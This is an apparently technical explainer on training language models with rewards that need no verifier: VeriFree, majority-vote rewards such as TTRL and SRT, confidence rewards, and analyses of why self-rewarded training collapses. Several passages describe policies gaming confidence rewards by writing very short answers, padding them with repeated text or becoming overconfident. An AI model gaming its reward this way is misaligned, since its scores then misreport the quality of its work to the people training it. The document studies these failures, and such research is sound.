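If a developer has a reference answer but no reliable way to match other answers to it, the policy's probabilities can replace the verifier. *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriFree, which lets the policy write its reasoning, then measures how likely the policy is to give the reference answer next.

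Suppose x is the problem, z the reasoning and y* the reference. If the policy π samples an answer y after z and earns 1 for an exact match, its expected reward is

E[reward] = π(y* | x, z)

VeriFree's reward for a piece of reasoning is the probability that the policy gives the reference answer after it. If that probability is 70%, exact matching gives a reward of 1 in seven attempts out of ten and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.7 every time. The average reward is the same, but VeriFree's signal is less noisy.

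The difference is most useful on hard problems. Suppose that after the reasoning in three rollouts, the model assigns the reference answer probabilities of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.3. With exact matching, all three rollouts earn 0 about 62% of the time, and the group then provides no training signal. VeriFree always gives the third rollout the highest reward.

Zhou and colleagues report that VeriFree matches or beats training with an LLM verifier on mathematics and on broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, including GPQA. It also uses less computation because it doesn't keep a second model in memory, and it has no separate judge that could wrongly accept an answer with no content.

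VeriFree still needs the reference answer y*, because its reward is based on the probability that the policy assigns to y*. If the reference is wrong, VeriFree rewards reasoning that leads to the wrong answer. But the reference also ties the reward to something outside the policy. If the reward were the probability of the policy's own chosen answer, the policy could raise it by becoming more confident.

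The equation holds only when just one piece of text counts as correct. If the reference is 1/2 and the policy tends to write 0.5, good reasoning receives little reward, as it does with character-by-character comparison. Gupta and Joshi report that adding equivalent answers to VeriFree helped only slightly.

Long answers add another difficulty. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its parts, called tokens, so one unlikely token can almost eliminate the reward. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the product is 0.081. RLPR, a method from 2025, uses the average instead, which is about 0.63.

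Using human verdicts as the standard, Gupta and Joshi report that RLPR's reward ranked a correct response to a general question above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for an LLM verifier and 61% for a rule-based checker. The reward can still give too little credit to a correct answer worded differently from the answer key. If the key is "the temperature falls", a policy that has reasoned correctly but is likely to write "it gets colder" will give most of the key's words a low probability.

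## Agreement among sampled answers as a reward

The majority-vote reward needs neither a reference answer nor a separate verifier. The policy answers a problem several times, and a short program finds the most frequent final answer and uses it as the label:

reward = 1 if the rollout's answer is the most frequent one in its group, and 0 otherwise

Suppose five of eight rollouts end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9. The five that end in 12 each get an advantage of +0.77, and the other three each get −1.29. If the right answer is 15, the update makes that answer less likely.

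All the information in this reward comes from the policy, apart from the problem itself and the rule for comparing answers. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), therefore concludes that consensus gives no independent guarantee of correctness.

### Related uses of agreement and confidence

Self-consistency is voting at answer time, in which a trained model answers a question many times and returns the most frequent answer. Its parameters stay the same, so every new question needs a full set of samples. Training on the vote changes the parameters, and *SeRL* (2025) describes the aim as a model whose single response is as accurate as the vote.

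Confidence and entropy rewards use the probabilities that the policy assigns to words, so they can score a single rollout without comparing it with others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, use confidence to weight the votes. *Beyond Majority Voting* defines it at each position from the k most probable next tokens:

C = −(1/k) × (log P₁ + … + log Pₖ)

C is higher when one token dominates. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give C = 2.31, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69. Entropy also measures how spread out the probabilities are, but it changes in the opposite direction.

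A model can assign high probability to a sampled answer that differs from the majority answer. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, had Qwen2.5-7B answer 198 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA-Diamond, 64 times each. When a rollout's answer differed from the most frequent one, the model typically gave the chosen letter at least 700 million times the probability of the next most likely letter. Among answers to the same question, this margin did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

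Semantic clustering extends voting to free text. A language model groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "the temperature falls" and "it gets colder", and a program counts the groups. Mistakes in the grouping can change the result.

### Which answers can be compared

Voting works best when each problem has one right answer that a program can extract and compare, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. If half the correct rollouts write 1/2 and the others 0.5, a character-by-character comparison splits their votes, and a wrong answer may win.

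The vote also splits when a problem has several right answers. If a task asks for any two numbers that add up to 100, ten correct rollouts may give ten different pairs. Essays and proofs in ordinary prose have no short answer to count. Programs rarely match word for word, so agreement methods for code compare the programs' outputs.

### The argument that agreement signals truth

The case for the majority-vote reward has four premises:

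1. A program can tell when two answers are the same.
2. Different lines of sound reasoning lead to the same right answer, while mistakes lead to many different wrong ones.
3. The right answer is therefore more probable than any single wrong answer.
4. With enough rollouts, the most probable answer is usually the most frequent one.

If all four hold, the most frequent answer is usually right. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the intuition behind self-consistency is that mistakes scatter across different answers. The right answer can therefore win with less than half the votes. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that even 20% can be enough if all the wrong answers differ from one another.

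Suppose the policy gives the right answer with probability 0.3 and each of seven wrong answers with probability 0.1. A vote of 64 rollouts then picks the right answer more than 95% of the time. If all the mistakes instead lead to the same wrong answer, its probability is 0.7, and the vote almost never picks the right one.

So the argument depends on wrong answers differing from one another, which they do more on some problems than others. A yes-or-no question has only one possible wrong answer, so every wrong rollout gives the same one. An open-ended calculation has many possible wrong answers, but a common misreading can still lead most rollouts to the same number.

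### Why one model is not a jury

Taking more samples supports only the last premise. Each rollout is an independent draw from the same policy, so as the number of rollouts grows, the share of each answer approaches the probability that the policy gives it. The vote therefore settles on the policy's most likely answer, but the extra rollouts add no evidence that this answer is correct.

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, applies to a question with two possible answers and voters who are each right with the same probability, above one half, independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters and approaches 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 3 is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

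Rollouts on a given problem are independent, as the theorem requires. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) finds almost no dependence between attempts at the same problem. The theorem also requires each voter to be right more often than wrong, and this condition can fail. All the rollouts share the same parameters, so if the policy tends to misunderstand a problem, each rollout is likely to misunderstand it.

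The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a tension between independence and competence. Voters who share evidence and habits of thought are independent only when we hold those common causes fixed, and some of those causes will be misleading. When they are, each voter is more often wrong than right, and enlarging the jury makes its majority more likely to be wrong.

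Suppose a policy answers two-option questions, and its sampled answers are right with probability 0.8 on 70% of the questions and 0.2 on the rest, or 62% of the time overall. If each sample were independently right with probability 0.62 on every question, the accuracy of a majority vote would approach 100% as the number of samples grew. The policy's majority vote instead approaches 70% accuracy, because its most likely answer is wrong on the other 30% of questions. A different model might favour the right answer on some of those, but more samples from the same policy will not help.

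Bahuguna's results show how often this happens on hard questions. A vote over 64 sampled answers was less accurate than a single answer on 56.6% of the problems for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. If the right answer has a probability of 0.3 and one wrong answer has 0.45, a single attempt succeeds 30% of the time and a large vote almost never does. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because it helped a minority of problems by larger amounts.

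Strong agreement was also an unreliable sign that an answer was correct. On the questions where the rollouts agreed most, the most frequent answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. These are small models tested on unusually hard questions, and wrong answers are more likely to coincide when there are only four options, so the results do not carry over directly to arithmetic problems.

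### How a wrong label can give right rewards

When the majority answer is used as the label and is wrong, most rewards can still be correct. Suppose that of 20 rollouts, 3 give the majority answer, which is wrong, 1 gives the correct answer, and 16 give other wrong answers. Those 16 earn 0, as they would with the true label. The only wrong rewards are the 1s for the three majority answers and the 0 for the correct answer, so reward accuracy is 80%.

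*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) calls this effect a "lucky hit". Its method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a policy on a test's questions without their answers. When training on the 2024 AIME began, the majority answers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right for 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards were right. The model's wrong answers varied widely, and its most frequent answers made up only 16.6% of all its answers.

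High reward accuracy can be misleading, though. In the example with 20 rollouts, GRPO gives each of the three majority answers an advantage of +2.38 and the correct answer −0.42. With the true label, the correct answer would have received +4.36. The checker accepts 3 of the 19 wrong answers and rejects the only correct one, so J is −0.16, and training on this group alone would push the policy toward the wrong majority answer.

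Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially answered AIME questions correctly on about 13% of attempts, so a checker that rejected every answer would have had a reward accuracy of roughly 87%, not far below the 92% for majority voting. The useful signal comes mainly from the 37% of questions with correct labels. On the other questions, the harm is limited by lucky hits, in which an answer receives the correct reward even though the label is wrong.

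When the majority answer is wrong, correct rewards become rarer as the policy's answers converge. If 12 of 20 rollouts gave the same wrong answer, 1 gave the correct answer and 7 gave other wrong answers, only those last 7 would receive the right reward.

### What TTRL and SRT achieved

Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 rollouts per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. The table shows single-attempt accuracy before and after training, with a separate training run for each test.

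| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 40.8 → 51.0 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 89.6 → 90.9 | not reported |

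Qwen2.5-Math-7B's well-known rise from 12.9 to 40.2 is the hardest gain to interpret, because the model had probably seen many of the benchmark problems and improves on MATH-500 even with random rewards. The gains on Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models are better evidence that the method works, although Mistral-Nemo gained nothing on the AIME. Most models improved least on GPQA-Diamond, where wrong answers are split among only three options.

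Part of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500, its accuracy on those problems rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, and its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Before training, the model had done worse on these problems than on medium-difficulty ones, which is hard to explain by a lack of mathematical skill. Many of its long responses probably hit the 3,072-token limit or never stated a readable answer. Rewarding agreement with the majority can correct this without known answers, because a response that never states an answer cannot match the majority.

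Training can raise a model's accuracy above that of its original majority vote, which is harder to explain. If the policy only learned to give its own majority answer every time, its accuracy should not exceed that of the original vote. Before training, a majority vote over 64 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of MATH-500 problems. After training, single attempts were right more often than that, and a new vote reached 85.2%, so many majority answers must have changed from wrong to right.

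Self-Rewarded Training (SRT) uses the same reward but trains on problems separate from the test problems. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 rollouts per problem and tested it on other competition problems, from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the easier AMC. Early in training, the policy improved about as fast as one trained on true labels. Peak accuracy was roughly double the original model's on all three training sets.

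With two of these sets, 12,000 problems from MATH and 919 from past AIME papers, SRT's peak performance matched that of training on true labels. With the 17,398 harder DAPO problems, SRT reached 75% of the final performance with true labels, then declined after 400 to 600 steps. Shafayat and colleagues tested only one model, from the family with the contamination problem, and averaged its 2025 AIME results with those from older tests, so it is unclear from the average how much of the gain came from memory.

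### Why errors on different problems can cancel

Wilson, Huang and Huang explain in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) how training on the vote can correct it. Each problem in a batch contributes a gradient, which is a proposed change to the shared parameters, and the update is the sum of these gradients.

In a batch of 64 to 128 problems, less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on a problem comes from that problem's own gradient, and the rest comes from the other problems. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem, and does serious damage only if many wrong labels push the policy in the same direction.

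The first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base contained 76 problems for which the majority answer was wrong but at least one rollout was right. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the update from majority-vote rewards would still increase the chance of a correct answer on 82% of them. For example, training on many correctly labeled problems may reinforce careful algebra, which could help the policy on a problem whose label is wrong.

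To measure the effect of label errors, they split the majority-vote update into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − β) G_true + E

G_true is the update that true labels would give on the same rollouts. The number β is the shrinkage, the fraction of that update that majority voting fails to deliver. E is the part at right angles to G_true, and its length divided by that of G_true is the misdirection, R. The cosine of the angle between the two updates is then

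cosine = (1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R²)

A cosine of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. After 20 steps of training on the vote, β was 0.020 and R was 0.239. The cosine was therefore 0.98/√(0.960 + 0.057), or about 0.97, which is an angle of about 14 degrees.

Shrinkage is mostly harmless because it acts like a lower learning rate. On average, random errors in the reward cause only shrinkage, with 1 − β equal to J.

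Misdirection changes what the policy learns, but it can cancel across problems. Suppose each problem contributes a signal of 1 unit in a direction that all the problems share and an error of 5 units in an unrelated direction of its own. Over 100 problems, the signals add up to 100, but the sum of the errors grows only with the square root of the number of problems, to about 50. Over 2,500 problems, the signal is 2,500 and the error is about 250.

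If the errors share a direction, they grow as fast as the signal. In large batches, the misdirection then approaches

R = ε (s_e / s_g) √(ρ_e / ρ_g)

where ε is the share of problems with a wrong label, s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of one problem's error and of its true gradient, and ρ_e and ρ_g measure how well the errors and the true gradients line up across problems. If ρ_e is zero, the misdirection disappears in a large enough batch, however many labels are wrong.

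Wilson and colleagues found that ρ_e was close to zero. For Qwen3-4B-Base before training, the average cosine between the true gradients of two problems was 0.022 where the majority was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. For the errors of majority voting, the average cosine was 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for random rewards. In the three models they measured, the shared signal outweighed the variation between problems once a batch contained 37 to 66 problems, and their batches had 256.

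### Correcting the cosine for noise

An update from a limited number of problems is noisy, which makes the raw cosines hard to read. Even two updates based on true labels differ considerably if they come from different problems. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the problems into two halves and compared updates across them. X is the cosine between the majority-vote update on one half and the true-label update on the other. Y compares the two true-label updates, and Z the two majority-vote updates. Noise lowers all three, and this ratio removes its effect:

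corrected cosine = X / √(YZ)

For Llama-3.2-3B, X was 0.360, Y was 0.371 and Z was 0.352, so the corrected cosine is 0.360/√(0.371 × 0.352), or about 1.00. The low value of X is therefore not evidence of poor agreement. An estimate can come out slightly above 1 by chance.

| Model | True labels against true labels (Y) | Majority vote against true labels (X) | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
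| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 1.00 (0.99–1.01) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.01 (0.97–1.02) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.371 | 0.360 | 1.00 (0.92–1.07) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.01 (0.94–1.07) |

In these measurements, the majority-vote update appears to point in the same direction as the true-label update on all five models. The intervals are wider for the Llama models, so their majority-vote updates could still be somewhat misdirected.

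The comparison covers only problems with both right and wrong rollouts, because true labels give no signal on the others. Majority voting often gives a signal on those problems, and if every rollout is wrong, it rewards a wrong answer. When Wilson and colleagues included these problems for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine was still 0.985, with an interval that includes 1, but the misdirection within the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. A training set with many problems beyond the policy's ability would therefore need larger batches to average out the errors.

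### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

To separate the effect of how many rewards are wrong from the effect of which ones are wrong, Wilson and colleagues took the true rewards for one set of rollouts from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and made two versions with errors. They reversed the rewards of randomly chosen rollouts in one version, and in the other they rejected the longest correct responses and accepted the shortest wrong ones.

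| Share of rewards reversed | Corrected cosine, random | Corrected cosine, by rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors did not change the direction of the update. The same number of errors chosen by length turned it away from the true direction, and at a 30% error rate it pointed slightly backwards, because every problem then pushed the policy towards short wrong answers and away from long correct ones. The shared wrong answers in Li, Pandey and Chen's multiplication experiment suggested the same danger.

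Majority voting gave 7.5% of these rollouts the wrong reward, and its corrected cosine was 0.997. INTUITOR, which rewards confidence directly, scored 0.902, or 0.969 after an adjustment for response length. On the two Llama models, the adjusted figures were only 0.79 and 0.76. A confidence reward favours confident-sounding responses on every problem, so its errors are correlated across problems. Majority voting avoids this when the policy's mistakes are specific to each problem.

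### Where true labels stay ahead

Two training runs may end with different policies even if their updates agree at each step. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same problems in the same order, once with majority-vote rewards and once with true labels. After 20 steps, they tested both policies on MATH-500.

| Measure | Gain from majority vote | Gain from true labels |
|---|---|---|
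| Single attempt | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
| Vote of 64 attempts | 2.6 points | 9.9 points |

Training on the vote produced about 90% of the improvement in single attempts but only about a quarter of the improvement in the vote, so most of its effect was sharpening.

Training corrected some wrong majority answers. The original model's majority vote was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, and after training the vote was right on 13 of those 66, or 19.7%. Resampling the same policy would change about 7% by chance. The policy had not trained on these problems, so the corrections must have come from what it learned on others.

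Larger batches did not clearly close the gap. After 10 steps, a run with 512 problems per batch was still 3.7 points behind true labels on a vote of 64, although the interval includes zero. Wilson and colleagues found one possible cause, a weak tendency for the same error to repeat across steps. The average cosine between the errors at two different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for true-label updates. The tendency was already detectable over nine steps, and real training runs last for hundreds.

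The labels also have to come from the current policy. Wilson and colleagues tried labelling the step-20 rollouts with the original model's majority answers. These labels were almost as accurate as the current policy's (33% compared with 35%), but the update delivered only 63% of the true signal, compared with 98% using the current policy's labels.

The training runs cover one Qwen model for 26 steps, so the evidence is strongest for the direction of early updates on large, varied batches. In contrast, Zuo and colleagues ran TTRL on the AIME for 80 passes over only 30 questions, fewer than the 37 to 66 at which the shared signal became dominant. With so few questions, errors are less likely to cancel within a batch, and the repeated passes give them more chance to accumulate. This account therefore does not fully explain TTRL's best-known result.

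## Why agreement rewards collapse and how outside checks help

Policies that train on their own majority vote usually improve at first and later get worse, even as their reward keeps rising. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He et al.) attributes both phases to sharpening, which makes already likely answers more likely, whether or not they are correct.

### Sharpening on one problem

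Suppose a policy trains on a single problem with the majority-vote reward and a KL penalty of weight β. If the reward stays fixed and training continues until nothing more can be gained, the result has a known form. The probability of each response grows by a factor of e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. Responses that end in the majority answer have r = 1, and all others have r = 0. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, one such full update changes it to

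p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With p = 0.4 and β = 1, the numerator is 0.4 × 2.718 = 1.087, so p′ = 1.087/1.687, or 0.64. A second full update, starting from the new policy, gives 0.83, and a third gives 0.93.

The calculation is the same whether or not the majority answer is right. If it is right, three updates raise accuracy on the problem from 40% to 93%. If it is wrong and the right answer started at 30%, the same updates reduce the right answer's probability to about 3.5%, because the probabilities of all the other answers shrink in the same proportion.

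### What the theorem assumes

In real training, the policy takes one small step towards p′ before the next vote. He and colleagues prove that p still converges to 1, assuming that the majority answer never changes and that p rises at every step.

The second assumption, as stated, is too weak to force p to 1. The sequence 0.4, 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875, … rises at every step but never passes 0.5. The proof in the appendix relies on a stronger condition that does force p to 1, which is that each step covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance from p to p′. If each step covers a tenth of that distance and β = 1, the gap between p and 1 eventually shrinks by about 6% per step. The faster rate in the theorem, a factor of e^(−1/β) per step, applies only if every step goes all the way to p′.

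The proof also measures the KL penalty from the current policy, so the reference point moves after every update. Developers usually measure it from the original policy, which stays fixed. With β = 1, the example above would then stop at 0.64.

The penalties used in practice are far too small to help much. He et al. normally used none, and a penalty with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. At that weight, e^(1/β) is e^200, so even a penalty with a fixed starting point allows p to get extremely close to 1.

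The theorem describes training on single problems well. He et al. trained a model on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer to each problem stayed the same, and its share of the rollouts rose from 7–15% at the start to 98.5–99.8% after 50 steps.

However, assuming a stable majority rules out the collapse that the theorem is supposed to explain. If every problem keeps its original majority answer, label accuracy cannot change. A policy whose vote is right on 40% of problems would end up right 40% of the time on single attempts, usually better than where it started. Accuracy can fall far below that level only if many correct majority answers become wrong, and sharpening the policy's answers to each problem separately cannot cause that.

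### How long the gains last

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 17,000 DAPO problems and tested it on the AIME and AMC. At first, the majority-vote reward worked at least as well as true labels. Later, the reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test scores fell.

They then varied the sampling temperature (which controls how random the policy's word choices are), the number of rollouts, the KL penalty and the number of problems in each update. These settings affected when the policy collapsed, but rarely whether it did. With the most stable combination, the policy collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes over the data.

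Policies collapsed sooner with more rollouts per problem. Those trained with 32 rollouts collapsed within 180 steps and those with 16 within 220, while those with 8 or fewer completed a full pass through the data without collapsing. A vote over more rollouts identifies the policy's most likely answer more reliably, which speeds up sharpening.

Confidence rewards failed in other ways. One reward was the probability of the whole response, which shrinks with every token. If each token has probability 0.9, a 10-token response scores 0.35 and a 100-token response scores 0.00003, so the policy learned to write very short answers.

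Two other rewards, which averaged entropy or log-probability over the tokens, led to repetition. If a 100-token answer has an average entropy of 0.5, adding 900 tokens of a perfectly predictable repeated phrase lowers the average to 0.05. Majority vote and self-certainty, which rewards next-token probabilities for being far from uniform, declined more slowly than these two. A vote only compares final answers, so padding or shortening the reasoning does not by itself increase the reward.

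To see whether such training corrects errors, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, using one of the averaged confidence rewards. The model's answer when it always picks the most probable next token changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only increased the model's confidence in its existing answer.

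Training on one problem could still help with another. He and colleagues chose six problems on which the most confident rollout was usually wrong and trained the model on each one separately. Each time, the model began to solve two problems outside the training set. Those two had also changed from wrong to right in the earlier experiment, so the model was probably already close to solving them.

### Why more problems make it worse

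The number of training problems had the clearest effect. He and colleagues trained on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Runs with 128 or fewer problems were stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. The outcomes for 32 and 512 problems were the same across three random seeds.

Sharpening alone would suggest the opposite. The 600 steps of training covered each of the 32 problems 600 times but each of the 16,384 only about once, so the policies that collapsed had trained less on each problem.

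He et al. suggest that a small training set leads to local overfitting, in which the policy memorises a few answers without changing much elsewhere. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original policy was about twice as large when training on 512 problems as when training on 32.

Wrong labels alone are not enough to cause collapse. He et al. trained on 32 problems for which the original policy's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority-vote labels were right, yet AIME and AMC scores had risen. This gain is weak evidence that the policy learned better reasoning, since Qwen models can also improve with random rewards.

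These results support test-time training on small sets of problems. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of the 2023 AMC, the policy improved on both the AMC and the AIME without collapsing.

### Using collapse to choose a model

He and colleagues also use collapse to predict how well a model will learn from true labels. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% when the model trains on its own majority vote. By then, almost every rollout gives the majority answer, and that answer is almost always wrong, even on easy problems.

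Seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families reached this point after 14 to 195 steps. Those that lasted longer generally gained more on the 2024 AIME when trained with true labels. Measuring this took 1.19 billion tokens, while training all seven on true labels took 6.66 billion.

Seven models are a small sample. Three collapsed at 14 to 22 steps and the other four at 112 to 195, so a strong correlation could mostly reflect one difference between these two groups. Although He and colleagues say that the measure requires no true labels, reward accuracy is defined by comparing the rewards given in training with the true rewards. Training uses no labels, but someone needs the correct answers to tell when reward accuracy has passed the threshold.

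### How problems pull one another

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for why more problems make collapse more likely. Some of the parameters the problems share push all the answers in the same direction, such as towards short answers or a particular number. In the extreme, a collapsed policy gives the same answer to every problem, as in Shafayat and colleagues' work. In Li, Pandey and Chen's experiment, the wrong answer 51 spread across multiplication problems in a similar way, but the errors there came from a fixed checker.

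Ding's simplest model has only yes-or-no problems. Each problem's preference is the sum of its own parameter and λ times a shared parameter, where λ measures how strongly the shared parameter affects it. If the policy answers "yes" with probability p and votes with three rollouts, the average pull towards "yes" is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Suppose p is 0.6 on half the problems and 0.4 on the other half. The pulls are +0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel and the shared parameter doesn't move. If random noise then shifts all the problems slightly towards "yes", to about 0.65 and 0.45, the pulls become +0.068 and −0.025. The difference moves the shared parameter further towards "yes", which increases the imbalance.

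When the policy is confident, training counteracts the same nudge. If p is 0.9 on half the problems and 0.1 on the rest, the nudge moves these values to about 0.92 and 0.12. The pulls are then +0.062 and −0.080, and because the negative pull is larger, the shared parameter moves back. Training amplifies the nudge when the policy gives its preferred answer less than about 79% of the time and counteracts it above that.

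Collapse therefore depends on a race. Each problem's own parameter gets only 1/N of the training signal when there are N problems, so more problems means that each takes longer to become confident. The shared parameter gets a signal from all of them, and an imbalance in it grows at a rate that does not depend on N. A larger training set gives the imbalance more time to grow before the problems become confident enough to resist it. By then, it has grown by a factor of e^Λ, where

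Λ = λ²NG and G = ln(0.096 / F₀)

Here 0.096 is the strongest possible pull and F₀ is the pull at the start of training. In Ding's simulations, collapse became likely when Λ passed about 2.6. If λ = 0.1 and the policy initially gives its preferred answers 62% of the time, F₀ is 0.0575 and G is 0.51. Collapse should then begin at about 2.6/(0.01 × 0.51), or 510 problems. In the simulations, it began at 536. With fewer problems, accuracy stayed near its initial 80%. With many more, the reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell to 50%.

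The predicted threshold is close to He and colleagues' threshold of between 128 and 512 problems, but this is a coincidence that depends on the chosen λ. Halving λ would raise the prediction to about 2,000, and nobody has measured λ in a large language model.

Ding tested the mechanism in a small Transformer that had to decide whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. In the ordinary version, training on the vote collapsed more often as the number of problems grew. Ding then made a version that runs the network twice, the second time with the two halves of the input swapped, and subtracts one output from the other. The subtraction cancels any change that pushes all answers the same way. This version collapsed only when Ding added a shared push back in.

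That is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse. The theory is worse at predicting which networks will collapse. Predictions based on measurements taken before training were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that the theory predicted would be safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. In some other networks, the predictions failed partly because the way problems affect one another changed during training, but that change was too small in this network to explain the collapses.

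Ding also tried rewarding a balanced mix of answers across problems. This stopped the network from giving the same answer every time, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on another pattern unrelated to the task. Ding did not test the theory on a pretrained language model.

### Do errors cancel or build up?

Wilson and colleagues found that vote errors on different problems point in unrelated directions and cancel across a batch. This seems to contradict the account above, but the two may describe different stages of training. In Ding's model, the pulls on the shared parameter also cancel at the start, so early measurements would show almost no shared error. Wilson and colleagues trained for only 26 steps, while He and colleagues' most stable run took about 1,000 steps to collapse.

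Wilson and colleagues also found a weak tendency for errors to repeat from one step to the next, consistent with a slowly growing shared error. Both accounts allow training on one problem to help with others. In Ding's theory, a network is harder to collapse when sharpening one problem raises confidence in the other problems' own answers. If this effect is strong enough, no number of problems causes collapse.

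They disagree about the value of large batches. If errors are unrelated, a large enough batch removes almost all of their effect on the direction of the update. But in Ding's simulations, collapse began at 355 problems with a batch of 8 and at only 765 with a batch of 128. A bigger batch reduces the initial imbalance, but exponential growth soon cancels that reduction.

Researchers also disagree about why small training sets are safe. Cancellation does not favor small sets, because errors cancel less completely across fewer problems. The local overfitting described by He and colleagues and the race described by Ding both predict that a policy trained on few problems will change less overall, so the measured KL divergence cannot distinguish between them. Repeating Wilson and colleagues' measurements throughout a run that collapses would be more informative. If Ding is right, errors on different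 problems should start to align before accuracy falls.

Whichever account is right, leaving out problems with wrong majority answers seems to prevent the collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), three Qwen3 models collapsed when trained on the majority vote, and label accuracy began falling before their test scores did. Training stayed stable when the researchers left out every problem with a wrong majority answer. They needed the true answers to do this, so a practical method would have to find the wrong majority answers with less outside information.

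### Buying true labels for some problems

One option is to get true answers to a few problems and use the vote for the rest. Choosing those problems at random doesn't work well. When Wang and colleagues replaced the vote with true labels on a random 20% of problems, the results were about the same as with no true labels.

Some wrong votes do much more harm than others. Wang and colleagues measure the harm by computing every rollout's advantage twice, once with the majority answer and once with the true answer, and taking the Euclidean distance between the two lists. Suppose five of eight rollouts answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 9. If 12 is right, the distance is 0. If 15 is right, it is about 5.3, since the vote rewards the wrong answer and penalises the right one. If none of the rollouts is right, the true advantages are all zero and the distance is about 2.8. Buying a label is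 therefore most useful when the vote is wrong but some rollouts are right.

This measure requires the true answer, so their method, CARE, predicts the measure with two small classifiers. These use the spread of answers, the lengths of the responses and the policy's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally as it writes). The first classifier estimates whether the vote is right, and CARE keeps the vote on the problems where it seems most reliable. The second picks which of the remaining problems seem most worth labelling, up to 20% of the total. CARE drops the rest from training, and it trains the classifiers on the labels it has obtained.

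The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority vote only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True labels for a random 20%, vote for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| True labels for the 20% with the most harmful votes, vote for the rest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
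| True labels for all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

CARE closed between 55% and 88% of the gap between voting and full supervision. It also beat the method in the fourth row, which used the true answers to find the most harmful votes but kept the remaining wrong ones. Dropping unreliable votes therefore seems to matter a lot. In another comparison, most of the selection methods did better when they ignored the vote and trained only on the problems with true labels.

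CARE uses the labels directly on only a fifth of the problems, but it also uses them to train the classifiers to recognize when the vote is unreliable. This extends the outside information to problems without labels.

### Asking Lean to check the vote

*JURY-RL* replaces the human answer with a formal proof. It still selects the most frequent answer among the policy's rollouts, but rollouts that match this answer earn a positive reward only if Lean verifies it. A popular mistake therefore earns nothing without a proof that Lean accepts.

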